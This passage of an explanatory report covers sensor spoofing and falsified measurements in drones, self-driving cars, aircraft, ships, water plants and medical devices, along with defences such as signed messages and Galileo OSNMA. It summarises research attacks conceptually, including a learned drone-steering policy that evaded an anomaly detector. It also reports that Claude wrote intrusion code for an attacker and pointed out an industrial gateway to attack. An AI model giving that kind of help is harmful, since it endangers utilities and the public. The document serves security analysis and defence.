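- They changed the label of a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker started a new track for the motorcycle and discarded the old one. The new track was too short for the predictor to use, so the software stopped predicting the real car's movements.
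- They delayed the LiDAR data by one second. The fused detector misplaced some objects and missed others, including a vehicle only 10 metres ahead.
- They shifted the car's estimated position by less than a metre. The software uses that position to place other vehicles on the map, so their paths shifted too, and it wrongly predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the car.

The experiments used a chain of three research models with no planner or brakes, the kind of simplified system the survey warns about. They show how an error can spread, but not how often a car would crash.

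### When feedback dampens a false signal and when it amplifies one

In the water tank, the controller turned a constant sensor error into an equal and opposite error in the level. Feedback responds quite differently to an error that swings back and forth. Take a machine that corrects its position at a speed proportional to the measured error:

rate of change of x = −k(x + a)

Here x is the true distance from the target, a is the false part of the measurement and k sets how strongly the machine corrects. If a swings with size A and frequency f, the machine's position swings with size:

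A × k/√(k² + (2πf)²)

When the controller's gain k is 1 per second, a false swing of one metre in the reading at 5 Hz moves the machine by only 3 cm, because each correction has barely begun when the error reverses. At 0.5 Hz the machine moves by 30 cm, and at 0.05 Hz by 95 cm. This is why flight controllers resist most rapid oscillations in a gyroscope's reading.

Feedback can also cause damage directly. Xiao and colleagues describe how false motion data make a stabiliser overcompensate and shake the object it should hold still. They consider the danger greatest with sensors that measure a rate of change, because the errors accumulate.

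A drone shows how quickly this can happen. If its gyroscope falsely reports a slow roll, the controller rolls the drone the other way until the reading is zero. The drone is then really turning, and its tilt grows with time. Tilt produces sideways acceleration, which builds up into speed and then distance. With a constant false rate b and no other correction, the drone's displacement after t seconds is roughly:

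g × b × t³/6

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a false rate of 0.06 radians per second (about 3.4 degrees), that is 10 cm after one second and 12 metres after five.

Real drones have other corrections. In *Blind Spot in Sensor Fusion*, Han and Kim tested how well these corrections work by simulating a hovering drone running PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. They compared the false rotation rate above with a false acceleration of 0.6 metres per second squared, chosen to have the same physical effect after one second. The figures are averages over 50 trials.

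| | False rotation rate | False acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the estimator began to correct the error | 2.46 s | 0.14 s |
| Largest distance from the starting position | 404.5 m | 2.2 m |
| Time at which the drone reached it | 49 s | 3 s |

The estimator can quickly check acceleration against the speed from satellite navigation, but no other sensor on the drone measures rotation rate, so it has to infer a gyroscope error from the drone's drift off position. The gyroscope reading also goes straight to the fast controller that drives the motors, so it takes effect before the estimator has corrected it. The comparison was slightly uneven because the false rotation acted on two axes and the false acceleration on only one, but this cannot explain a 184-fold difference.

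### Tests on drones and moving vehicles

Han and Kim chose the gyroscope partly because they regard simple GPS spoofing of drones as "trivially detectable" by modern fusion and failsafes. Zhang, Luo and colleagues note that satellite spoofing is often accurate only to within metres and that fusion reduces its effect. These objections probably hold for a crude signal that makes the position jump, but they are weaker for a slow drift, which can pull the fused estimate along with it. Even if the spoofing is detected, a failsafe may make the drone land, which may be all the attacker wants.

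Han and Kim used reinforcement learning to train an attack policy that steers a drone instead of just pushing it off course. The policy keeps adjusting the false rotation rate as the estimator adapts. It brought the drone into a target area with a radius of 10 metres in 85.1 per cent of attempts, and 76 per cent of the successful attacks evaded an advanced anomaly detector. The policy also worked on ArduPilot without retraining, and in real flights it diverted a drone into a chosen area. But Han and Kim assumed that the attacker could already inject any false rate and observe the drone's movements. They describe the results as an upper limit on what such an attacker could do, not a complete physical attack.

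*SLAMSpoof* reports the first real-world attack on a ground robot's LiDAR-based positioning over a long drive. Attacks on the object detection of moving vehicles had been limited to speeds of about 5 km/h. Sato and colleagues then built a laser system that finds a car's LiDAR with an infrared camera and keeps aiming at it. In their test, a person drove the car at up to 60 km/h on a private road, and the attack began when the car was about 110 metres away. The aim was to hide a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane.

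The table shows how often the detector missed the pedestrian. The figures for attacked sensors are for 60 km/h. The researchers used their faster-pulsing attack against the Hesai AT128 because that sensor has pulse fingerprinting, which the Livox Horizon lacks.

| Distance to the pedestrian | Livox Horizon, no attack | Livox Horizon, attack | Hesai AT128, no attack | Hesai AT128, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
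| 50–60 m | 6% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 11% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 0% | 100% | 47% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 0% | 96% | 51% | 50% |
| 10–20 m | 0% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

At 60 km/h the car needs 20 metres to brake, not counting reaction time. With the Livox unit, the attack hid the pedestrian almost completely until it was too late to stop. The result for the Hesai unit is less clear. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about as often without the attack as with it, so the attack seems to have lost its effect while the car could still brake. Sato and colleagues attribute the decline to their receiver, which did not always pick up the LiDAR's pulses, and they expect better equipment to fix it.

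These runs measured only the detector's performance. To see what a car would do, the researchers used a small vehicle controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable model of an SUV. Under attack, it drove into the model at 5 km/h. In another test, the researchers injected a ghost wall while the vehicle was travelling at 15 km/h, and it stopped and remained stationary for as long as the attack lasted.

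This is stronger evidence than any simulation, because real lasers changed the behaviour of a self-driving vehicle. However, the vehicle was an easy target, because its LiDAR had a predictable scan pattern, its detector grouped points by a simple clustering rule, and it apparently had no camera or radar to check the LiDAR's readings against. Sato and colleagues think a crash at high speed is very likely to be feasible, but so far high speed and self-driving software have been tested only in separate experiments.

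### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst documented harm from a false reading in an automatic control system occurred on the Boeing 737 MAX, and involved neither an attacker nor AI. The aircraft's Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the airflow. The aircraft had two of these angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS relied on only one.

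On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board, according to ATSB's *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*. The official Indonesian account, KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), found that a recently installed sensor was off by 21 degrees. With an error that large, the reading stayed too high even as the nose came down, so MCAS kept pushing the nose down. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) lists the reliance on a single sensor among the nine contributing factors in the Indonesian report. Comparing the two sensors would have exposed their disagreement, which was reason enough to switch MCAS off.

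The designers had counted on the pilots to limit the harm. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, Boeing followed official guidance in assuming that pilots would respond within three seconds, and did not test repeated false activations in a simulator. The Lion Air crew took longer to respond and did not understand what was happening. The same aircraft had similar problems on its previous flight, after the faulty sensor was fitted, but had landed. Nobody fixed the fault because the entry in the defect log was incomplete, according to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019).

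Less than five months later, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed shortly after takeoff from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) also attributed this crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading. Airlines around the world had to ground the aircraft for 20 months, according to Flightradar24.

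Investigators still disagree about why the second sensor failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's production, while the NTSB concluded that a foreign object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. France's BEA (2023) agreed about the role of MCAS but wanted a closer analysis of what the crew did between the loss of the vane and the first MCAS command, when the reading was already false.

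## Which deployments are most exposed to sensor attacks?

The false reading on the 737 MAX was dangerous because the software relied on one sensor and the pilots had little time to work out what was wrong. A deliberate attack also requires access to the signal, a system that accepts the signal without checking its source, and someone who gains from the result.

Five conditions help compare deployments. Reach is whether an outsider can influence the measurement from a distance. Authentication is whether the system can check where a measurement came from. Dominance is whether one source outweighs the others in the state estimate or is the only source. Time is how long people have to notice a wrong reading and take over. Motive is who gains from an attack. It explains why self-driving cars have seen few attacks even though researchers have fooled them in many ways, while airliners receive thousands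 of false signals a month that are meant for drones and missiles.

### Aircraft

Anyone with a transmitter can reach a GNSS receiver, and Strohmeier, Figuet and Monstein note that this weakness has been known since at least the early 1990s. Armies exploit it most, to make enemy weapons miss, and airliners within range pick up the same signals. According to CANSO's guide for air traffic control providers, *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference* (2026), the aviation industry began to notice a significant increase in interference in August 2023, and civil operators are not the direct targets.

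The best regional counts come from SkAI Data Services, a Swiss aviation consultancy that shared its data with Peter Ball of the BBC World Service. His May 2026 report is available in Spanish in El Mostrador as *La invisible guerra aérea por el control de los GPS*. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, also tracks how often aircraft lose the GPS signal and published the latest rates in a risk assessment (IATA, 2026).

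| What was counted | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Flights reporting spoofing in the Gulf (SkAI) | 14 in January 2026, 99 in February | 5,381 in March 2026 |
| Flights reporting spoofing in the Baltic region (SkAI) | 17,243 in 2024 | 59,447 in 2025 |
| GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | 28.1 in 2021 | 57.1 in 2025 (provisional) |

Jamming and spoofing jumped in the Gulf after the American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February. Worldwide, they affected an average of more than 800 flights a day in the first months of 2026.

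Incident reports probably miss most GPS interference with aircraft. IATA (2025) received 10,497 reports of spoofing from January 2023 to September 2024, fewer than SkAI counted in the Baltic region in 2024 alone. With jamming included, IATA received 0.77 reports per 1,000 flights, while onboard data showed 39.9 GPS losses per 1,000 flights in 2023 and 56.1 in 2024. The rate of recorded losses is at least 50 times the rate of reports, although the two may cover different sets of flights and a receiver can lose its signal for harmless reasons.

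It also makes growth in reports hard to interpret. Reported spoofing rose 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, according to IATA (2026), but some of that rise may be because crews have learned to recognise it. The onboard data do not have this problem, and they show that the rate of GPS losses doubled in four years, although it hardly changed between 2024 and 2025.

Sweden and five neighbouring countries jointly reported that nearly 123,000 flights in the Baltic region were disrupted in the first four months of 2025, according to GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming*. In April, more than 27 per cent of the region's flights were affected. SkAI's figure for all of 2025 is less than half as high, probably because it covers only spoofing and most of the disruption was jamming.

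EASA, the European aviation regulator, keeps a list of the airspace most affected by jamming and spoofing. It treats an area as possibly jammed when many aircraft there broadcast a poor-quality position, and it looks for spoofing where two successive positions would imply an impossible speed. On 25 November 2026, the list for the previous week had 43 regions, six of them marked for spoofing, including the Emirates, Yangon and Lahore. This method would miss a carry-off attack that moved an aircraft's position slowly, so the recorded spoofing may be mostly crude.

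Crude spoofing is easy to notice. When a Royal Air Force plane carrying the British defence secretary flew over Estonia in May 2026, its transponder placed it 300 km away, moving at 11 km/h over a lake near St Petersburg. The pilots switched to an older, less accurate navigation system. More than 100 passenger aircraft in the area also broadcast false positions that day.

Spoofing affects an aircraft's warning systems more than its navigation. A terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map, so a false position can trigger an order to pull up at 37,000 feet. IATA's reports from 2023 and 2024 include 8,896 ground-proximity warnings. Tanja Harter, president of the European Cockpit Association, told the BBC that pilots may have to switch off or ignore these alarms, which would leave them unprotected if a mountain really were ahead. A Eurocontrol presentation obtained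 by the BBC described spoofing as a fundamental threat to current cockpit safety principles, a more worried tone than the agency takes in public.

IATA's summary of its 2025 safety report links none of that year's 51 accidents to GNSS interference. An airliner has inertial sensors and can use ground beacons, so it rarely depends on GNSS alone, and a crew at cruising height usually has minutes to ask a controller for help. Smaller aircraft have fewer backups. Sam Rutherford, a British pilot, lost his navigation systems and autopilot near the border between Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, and reached Oman using a magnetic compass and a controller's directions. He told the BBC that bad weather, low fuel and darkness would have made the situation very different. Learned components play little part in airliner navigation, which relies on conventional filters and autopilots.

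States are unlikely to lose their motive for interfering with GNSS. The International Telecommunication Union, which sets international radio rules, lets them do so for security or defence. The trade magazine Inside GNSS reports that India used interference against Pakistani military aircraft in May 2025 and that spoofing later spread into civilian airspace, where more than 10 per cent of flights in the Delhi region have reported it.

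### Ships

Ships use the same satellite signals and broadcast the resulting position to other vessels through the automatic identification system (AIS), so a false position on one ship also misleads its neighbours. In March, during the war with Iran, JMIC (2026), a naval information centre for merchant shipping, recorded more than 600 GNSS disruption events in 24 hours around the Strait of Hormuz and nearby waters. By early May, interference there was sporadic and below the March level (JMIC, 2026).

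Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* reports that interference affected about 1,100 ships. Their reported positions moved to airports, inland towns and a nuclear power plant. Such positions are easy to dismiss, and a crew on open water can check them against radar and the view from the bridge. But a ship at 12 knots covers about 370 metres a minute, so its crew has less time to check in a crowded strait. In separate advice on interference, JMIC told crews not to rely entirely on electronic navigation or the autopilot.

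Both sides in the war used jamming and spoofing, partly to protect themselves from drones, according to Lloyd's List, a shipping newspaper. It also mentions that interference can hide an illegal transfer of cargo between two ships. This motive does not apply to aircraft. The crew of such a ship may welcome the false position, which deceives the people tracking the vessel from shore.

### Drones and road vehicles

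Drones are unusually exposed, and the interference that disrupts airliners and ships is often aimed at them. Many small drones have no independent source of position besides GNSS, their operator may be kilometres away, and an error can carry them into an obstacle within seconds. Armies and airport or prison guards all have reasons to bring them down. The evidence includes wartime jamming and spoofing as well as test flights, such as those in which Han and Kim diverted a real drone by falsifying its gyroscope data.

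Interference is also a reason for using learned components in drones. In *Battle To Control GPS And Radio Signals Raises Civilian Safety Concerns*, Gaur interviewed Federico Mantellassi of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who called jamming and spoofing a key justification for adding AI to weapons. A drone that navigates and picks targets by itself needs no radio link, and it can use cameras instead of GNSS. But cameras and neural networks have weaknesses of their own, and without a remote pilot who might notice that something is wrong, people have less time to intervene.

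Road vehicles are nearly the opposite of airliners. Anyone at the roadside can reach their LiDAR and cameras, which mostly accept any light with the expected characteristics. The vehicles' control loops rely heavily on learned perception. At 60 km/h a car covers its 20-metre braking distance in little more than a second, so a passenger or remote supervisor cannot be expected to step in. But attackers have little apparent reason to use a complicated laser attack when dropping a brick from a bridge would do similar damage. The strongest evidence is still Sato and colleagues' tests on real vehicles, and there seems to be no public record of anyone using falsified measurements to crash a self-driving car in ordinary traffic.

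### Water and process plants

A plant's sensors sit behind a fence, so an outsider normally has to come in through the network. Small utilities often make that easy. Staff need to check remote pumps and water towers, so they or a contractor connect the PLC to a cellular modem, sometimes without a password. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) observed malicious activity against more than 100 exposed water systems in July 2026, most commonly through PLCs attached to such modems, according to SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026).

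An intruder inside a PLC can cause damage by falsifying a measurement the controller acts on, as in the tank that overflowed. But it is usually simpler to change the control logic, the program that determines when the pump runs, so that it switches the pump on directly. The intruder then uses false readings mainly to keep people and alarms from reacting.

Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges and came to light in 2010, combined malicious commands with a replay attack. The commands did the physical damage, and the replay attack kept the protective systems from stopping it. Ralph Langner, a German control-systems specialist, described in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) how one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure in the centrifuges rise. The plant's own program kept running, but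 it received the recorded readings, so it did not respond to the rising pressure, and the operators saw no reason to act.

No attack as elaborate has become public since, but American agencies have documented falsified displays. On 7 April 2026, the FBI and six other agencies issued a joint advisory, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*. Since at least March, intruders had been tampering with PLC project files, which hold the control program, and with the data on operators' screens. The targets included water systems, energy companies and local governments. In a few cases, the tampering disrupted operations and caused financial loss.

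If the display shows 2.0 m while the PLC still receives the true level of 2.6 m, an automatic cut-off will work as usual, but the person watching the display will be deceived. A false display matters wherever a person is the last safeguard, like the operator at Taum Sauk.

In July the agencies added evidence that the intruders had altered logic. At one American site, they loaded a program that kept the normal functions but overrode the instructions that held the process within safe limits. The changes the agencies found also disabled alarms and emergency shutdowns, so a plant could become unsafe without its operators being warned. These safeguards would not respond even if all the plant's measurements were correct.

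A few days after that update, on 26 and 27 July, attackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Braham's water plant went offline, and the city asked residents to use less water (The Hacker News, 2026). Plymouth lost contact with two water towers and several sewage pumping stations and ran them by hand. State officials had not identified the attackers when Stengle and Tucker (2026) reported on the case for the Associated Press. US intelligence agencies considered Iran the likely culprit (*U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

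The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) says that utilities in at least seven states reported similar incidents. The effects included flooding and a loss of pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into pipes. CISA (2026) added that some places had to issue boil-water notices.

The intruders mostly changed the PLCs' network addresses and passwords, so operators could no longer see readings or send commands. This resembles jamming more than spoofing, since hardly any of the activity involved a falsified measurement. At least one organisation also reported altered control logic.

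Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, published the longest account of the group it holds responsible for the tampering on 30 November 2026. ThreatRoundup's *CyberAv3ngers Built an 18-Month Toolkit to Rewire US Water PLCs* (2026) summarises it. The group, CyberAv3ngers, spent 18 months assembling more than 65 rented servers, many with ordinary engineering software for several manufacturers' controllers. The controllers were reachable from the internet, and the group used no malware. Siemens, which took part in the research, found no previously unknown flaws in its own products.

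The account is strongest on these preparations. Unit 42's own network data show the group probing 16 organisations on one day in November 2025 and exchanging messages with controllers in American state government and university networks in March 2026. Unit 42 cites the American agencies for the rewritten safety logic, as IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) makes clear, so the two reports do not confirm each other on it. Unit 42 does not claim that any water became unsafe to drink.

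The table separates what attackers did to the measurements from what they did to the controls. It includes an attack on an Israeli food producer that Help Net Security describes.

| Case | Measurements or displays | Control logic, settings or commands | Physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Recorded readings replayed to the controller and operators | Malicious code took over valves and motors | Broken centrifuges |
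| CyberAv3ngers, from November 2023 | Slogans on operator screens | Control logic replaced; at least 75 devices compromised | Disruption |
| American PLCs, from March 2026 | Values on operator screens falsified | Logic altered; alarms and shutdowns disabled | Disruption in a few cases |
| American water systems, July 2026 | Readings unavailable | Addresses and passwords changed; at least one report of altered logic | Flooding, loss of pressure |
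| Israeli food producer, 2026 | None reported | Valves switched to manual and held open | Destroyed compressors |

In the cases after Stuxnet, the attackers already controlled the machine that received the measurements, so they had little need to falsify them. None of the published accounts of these cases describes a learned policy in the control loop, but the industry has begun to use such policies, as in the chemical plant that Yokogawa automated.

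### Power grids, traffic signals and buildings

Power grids are highly vulnerable in theory, since a few coordinated false readings can shift the state estimate without changing the residual. But an attacker needs the grid's current layout, and grids have many overlapping meters and staffed control rooms. The evidence for false data injection against state estimation comes from simulation. In the best-known grid attacks, in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016, intruders sent commands that opened circuit breakers, without needing to falsify measurements. Learned models are common in demand forecasting but rarely operate the grid directly.

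If a traffic signal uses radio reports from vehicles, any driver who can forge those reports can attack it and has an obvious motive to do so. In the Cologne simulation, false reports shortened the wait on the attacker's road and lengthened it elsewhere. The harm is mostly delay, because signal cabinets normally contain a separate device that prevents conflicting green lights. Signals run by learned policies are still mostly a research subject.

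Buildings and data centres are among the few places where a learned controller has run physical equipment in live trials. Their temperature sensors are indoors, and an intruder would generally need access to the building's network. A mild error in an office wastes energy or makes people uncomfortable for hours before it damages anything, while a full data centre can overheat within minutes of losing its cooling. Research on falsified measurements in this setting is mostly simulated, but attackers do target the controllers these facilities use. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a joint advisory from the NSA and others in August, lists commercial facilities among the most targeted sectors.

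### Medical devices

An automated insulin pump is part of a small closed loop. A sensor under the skin estimates the patient's glucose level every few minutes and sends the estimate by short-range radio to a controller, which sets the dose. The dose depends overwhelmingly on this one sensor. The pump can later make up for insulin it withheld because of a falsely low reading, but it cannot remove excess insulin it delivered because of a falsely high one. The patient then has to eat sugar before their glucose drops too far, which is difficult while asleep.

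In tests described in *Hijacking an Insulin Pump* (2011), Chunxiao Li, Anand Raghunathan and Niraj Jha took control of a commercial system by imitating its radio messages. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration warned that someone nearby could change the settings of certain older Medtronic pumps, but it knew of no patient harmed this way. That weakness involved commands rather than glucose readings. Newer devices generally protect their radio links better, and most calculate doses with conventional formulas. An attacker has to get close to one particular person, so attacks on insulin pumps are unlikely to reach the scale of GNSS spoofing.

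### How the settings compare

The last column gives the strongest evidence for falsified measurements, leaving out attacks that only changed commands or logic.

| Setting | Reach and authentication | One dominant source? | Time to intervene | Who gains | Learned component | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | Open radio signal, rarely authenticated | Seldom in airliners | Minutes | Armies, with airliners as bystanders | Rare | Attacks in service |
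| Ships | Open radio signal, rarely authenticated | Often GNSS | Minutes | Armies, smugglers | Rare | Attacks in service |
| Drones | Open radio signal, rarely authenticated | Often GNSS | Seconds | Armies, site guards | Increasingly common | Attacks in service |
| Road vehicles | Light and objects at the roadside, mostly unauthenticated | Depends on the design | About a second | Unclear | Central | Tests on real equipment |
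| Water and process plants | Through the network, often unauthenticated | Often one sensor per tank | Minutes to hours | Hostile states, extortionists | Rare | Attacks in service, mainly on displays |
| Power grids | Through the network, authentication varies | No | Minutes | Hostile states | Mainly forecasting | Simulation |
| Traffic signals | Radio reports, authentication varies | Vehicle reports | Minutes | Drivers | Mostly research | Simulation |
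| Buildings and data centres | Through the network, often unauthenticated | Depends on the design | Minutes to hours | Extortionists | Some live use | Simulation |
| Insulin pumps | Short-range radio, authenticated in newer models | One glucose sensor | Hours, less at night | Someone targeting one person | Rare | Tests on real equipment |

Drones are the most exposed, since they do badly on all five conditions. Small water utilities probably come next. Large airliners receive far more false signals than either, but their crews and other instruments compensate for most of the effect.

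Apart from attacks on drones, most sensor attacks on deployed systems have occurred in settings with few learned components. The simplest explanation is that few learned controllers are in service and attackers have had little to gain, but these controllers could also be harder to attack than laboratory results suggest. As more of them enter service, the small number of past attacks will become a less reliable guide to future risk.

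A change in design can also make a system less exposed. In January 2026, during protests in Iran, someone spoofed the GPS units in Starlink satellite internet terminals, which then lost 30 to 80 per cent of their data packets. Inside GNSS reports that users restored the connection by switching to the terminal's own estimate of its position. The false signal was still present, but the terminal no longer relied mainly on it.

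### Does a lack of engineering knowledge keep sabotage rare?

Attackers seldom cause severe damage to a plant, even though outsiders can reach many PLCs. Help Net Security, drawing on the security company Kaspersky's review of about 40 industrial incidents, argues that attackers lack the engineering knowledge. Sending a command to a valve is easy, but few intruders know which valve position will destroy a machine.

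Two cases from the second quarter of 2026 appear to support the argument. At the Israeli food producer, an intruder opened valves in the refrigeration system, and liquid carbon dioxide flooded and destroyed the compressors. Engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. In the other case, ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, never operated a valve because an error in the check for its targets made it delete itself.

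Neither case is clear-cut. The main evidence that the first intruder understood refrigeration is that the compressors broke, but someone who opened every valve on the screen might also have broken them. ZionSiphon's developers did know what would cause harm, since the security company Darktrace found that they meant to raise chlorine levels and maximise flow and pressure. They lacked programming skill at least as much as engineering knowledge, and failed because their code for recognising targets was faulty and their code for communicating with controllers was unfinished.

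The July attacks on American water systems are a stronger objection. The attackers changed passwords, which requires no understanding of hydraulics, yet the attacks led to flooding and a loss of pressure. An attacker needs engineering knowledge to choose the damage, but losing the controller will cause some damage in any system that cannot run without it.

The argument is strongest for hidden attacks. Stuxnet's developers had to know how centrifuges fail, and the developers of fast16 had to know which simulations mattered to a weapons designer. Keeping a measurement false for a long time also requires knowing which other readings would reveal that it is false. Even in a replay attack, the attacker still has to work out what to do to the process while the recording plays.

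Such attacks may also be rare partly because attackers are holding back. A state with access to a rival's water systems may save that access for a crisis, and outsiders can't distinguish this from not knowing how to use it. The NSA and its partner agencies judged that the attackers probing Siemens controllers in 2026 were probably doing reconnaissance and preparing for later disruption.

Those attackers used AI to write their tools. The agencies concluded that this dramatically reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack scripts for industrial controllers. They based this conclusion on scripts found in use, but did not report that any such script had damaged a plant.

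Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a campaign against nine Mexican government bodies, which included an intrusion at Monterrey's water utility. Claude wrote a 17,000-line program for the intrusion and improved it as the attacker reported results. The attacker was looking for data to steal until Claude identified an industrial gateway on the network as a valuable target. The attacker told Claude to attack the gateway, and Claude tried common passwords, which failed because the utility had chosen strong ones. The security company Dragos found no sign that the attacker ever saw the equipment behind the gateway.

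AI therefore already supplies some of what ZionSiphon's developers lacked, such as working code and the ability to recognise industrial equipment. There is no published case in which it supplied the process knowledge used to break a machine, but that knowledge may now be less scarce. The intruders in the American campaign copied project files from the PLCs, and these files contain the control logic and often the safe limits of the process. An attacker could use a model that can read them to work out which limit matters, a job that once required an engineer who knew the type of plant.

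## How can a system establish that its measurements are genuine?

An authentication code or digital signature protects a measurement on its way to the controller. But if someone alters the physical signal before the sensor digitises it, no digital security applied afterwards can repair the data (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016, *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors*). To establish that its measurements are genuine, a system therefore has to protect the sensor or test the physical environment, as well as check messages.

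### Signed messages in industrial plants

Secure versions of the common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s, but many plants still don't use them. In February 2026 CISA published *Barriers to Secure OT Communication*, which draws on interviews with operators in the water, transport, chemical, energy and food sectors. (OT, or operational technology, is the equipment that runs physical processes.) Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the operators' reasons for not adopting them.

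Operators' main concern about signing messages was cost. Upgrading a component so that it can sign its messages may cost as much as the component itself, and sometimes there are licence fees too. Operators also worried about delay. IEC 61850, a standard for electrical substations, allows certain protection messages no more than 3 milliseconds from end to end, and an old device with a slow processor might miss that limit if it also had to compute a signature. Another concern was that certificates, the digital documents that tie a key to a device, expire. A controller that enforces the expiry date could discard a critical safety message, so some operators considered not enforcing it at first.

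Part of the reluctance arose because many operators wrongly assumed that secure communication means encrypting everything, which would make faults harder to trace. Signing alone leaves the readings legible. CISA recommends signing messages broadly, encrypting only sensitive data such as passwords, and starting with remote access and firmware uploads. If a device is too old to sign its messages, a gateway can sign the traffic between parts of the network, although anyone with access to the wiring between the gateway and the device can still forge messages.

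Signing measurements stops an outsider on the network from injecting false data, and including a counter or timestamp also stops them from replaying old data. An adaptive attacker can take over a PLC that holds a key instead of breaking the signature.

### Galileo's delayed keys

Authentication is harder in satellite navigation because, if every receiver held the same secret key, anyone who extracted it from one receiver could forge signals for all the others. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, avoids this with Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which releases each key only after the data it protects.

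A Galileo satellite broadcasts its navigation data, which include its orbit and the time. It then sends a 40-bit tag computed from those data and a key that is still secret. It releases the key in a later 30-second block of the message. The receiver stores the data and the tag, waits for the key, and checks the tag by recomputing it. An attacker can also read the key once it is released, but by then it is too late to forge a tag that the receiver would accept.

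The receiver must also check that the key itself came from Galileo. The operator generates the keys in advance as a chain:

K_i = Hash(K_{i+1})

The sender releases its keys in the reverse of the order in which it generated them, starting from the root key K₀, which carries a digital signature. Hashing a newly released key gives the previous one, so any receiver can trace it back to the root. Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards to find the next key.

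OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Since December 2025, every newly registered truck and bus in the EU has needed an OSNMA-capable smart tachograph, which records driving times. Elsewhere, receivers benefit only if manufacturers build the protocol into them.

OSNMA's tags cover the contents of the message but not its arrival time, and *Assessment of cryptographic approaches for a quantum-resistant Galileo OSNMA* (2023) lists live rebroadcasting and offline recordings as attacks that OSNMA does not protect against. OSNMA does not stop jamming either. A second Galileo service, the Signal Authentication Service, will authenticate the ranging signal, but it was not yet operational when *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution* (2026) appeared in September. The service should make it much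 harder to forge a signal with a chosen delay. A plain relay would probably still work, since it copies the whole signal, including the authenticated part.

Old recordings ought to fail a separate check. The receiver compares the time in the message with its own clock and continues only if:

|clock time − message time| < B

The limit B is typically 30 seconds or less. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) bypassed this limit in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* by also falsifying the receiver's clock. Many receivers set their clocks from an internet time server or a host computer, often without authentication. One commercial receiver rejected replays more than 30 seconds old, but accepted one about 150 seconds old after the researchers set its clock back to match. Another accepted a recording more than two days old.

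Turning back the receiver's clock also lets an attacker forge messages outright. Galileo has already published the keys for any past date, so the attacker can compute valid tags for an invented message. The second receiver reported authenticated positions at four places in three oceans, on dates as early as August 2023. The researchers' small transmitter worked reliably only up to four metres away, and an attacker also needs access to the clock. Stronger keys would not have prevented the forgery, because it did not involve breaking the cryptography.

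Wang and colleagues recommend authenticated time servers and receivers that reject implausible backward jumps in time. A receiver can also rely on its internal clock for roughly B divided by the daily drift before someone has to set it again. With B at 15 seconds and a drift of half a second a day, that is 30 days. A smaller B leaves less room for replay, but someone has to set the clock more often.

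### Hardening the sensor

The most direct defence against sound, light or radio energy aimed at a sensor is to keep the unwanted signal out. A better filter ahead of the digitiser removes frequencies that would otherwise appear as slow false movements, a more linear amplifier creates fewer false tones, and shielding blocks the signal before it reaches the circuits. Xiao and colleagues caution that filters and shields can weaken the wanted signal or make the sensor larger and more expensive. They also describe a dummy circuit that picks up the same electromagnetic interference as the real sensor but does not respond to the quantity being measured, so any signal on the dummy must be interference.

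Randomised sampling makes it harder to create a steady false reading with a tone at a multiple of the sampling rate. A 20,000 Hz tone completes a cycle in 50 microseconds. If the sensor delays each sample by a random time between 0 and 50 microseconds, the samples fall all over the cycle, while the real movement hardly changes in so short a time. For a false signal of size A, the average of N samples is then wrong by about:

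A/√(2N)

With 50 samples, the error falls to a tenth of A. An attacker who knows the method still cannot predict the delays. But a tone loud enough to saturate the amplifier creates a constant offset, which averaging does not remove.

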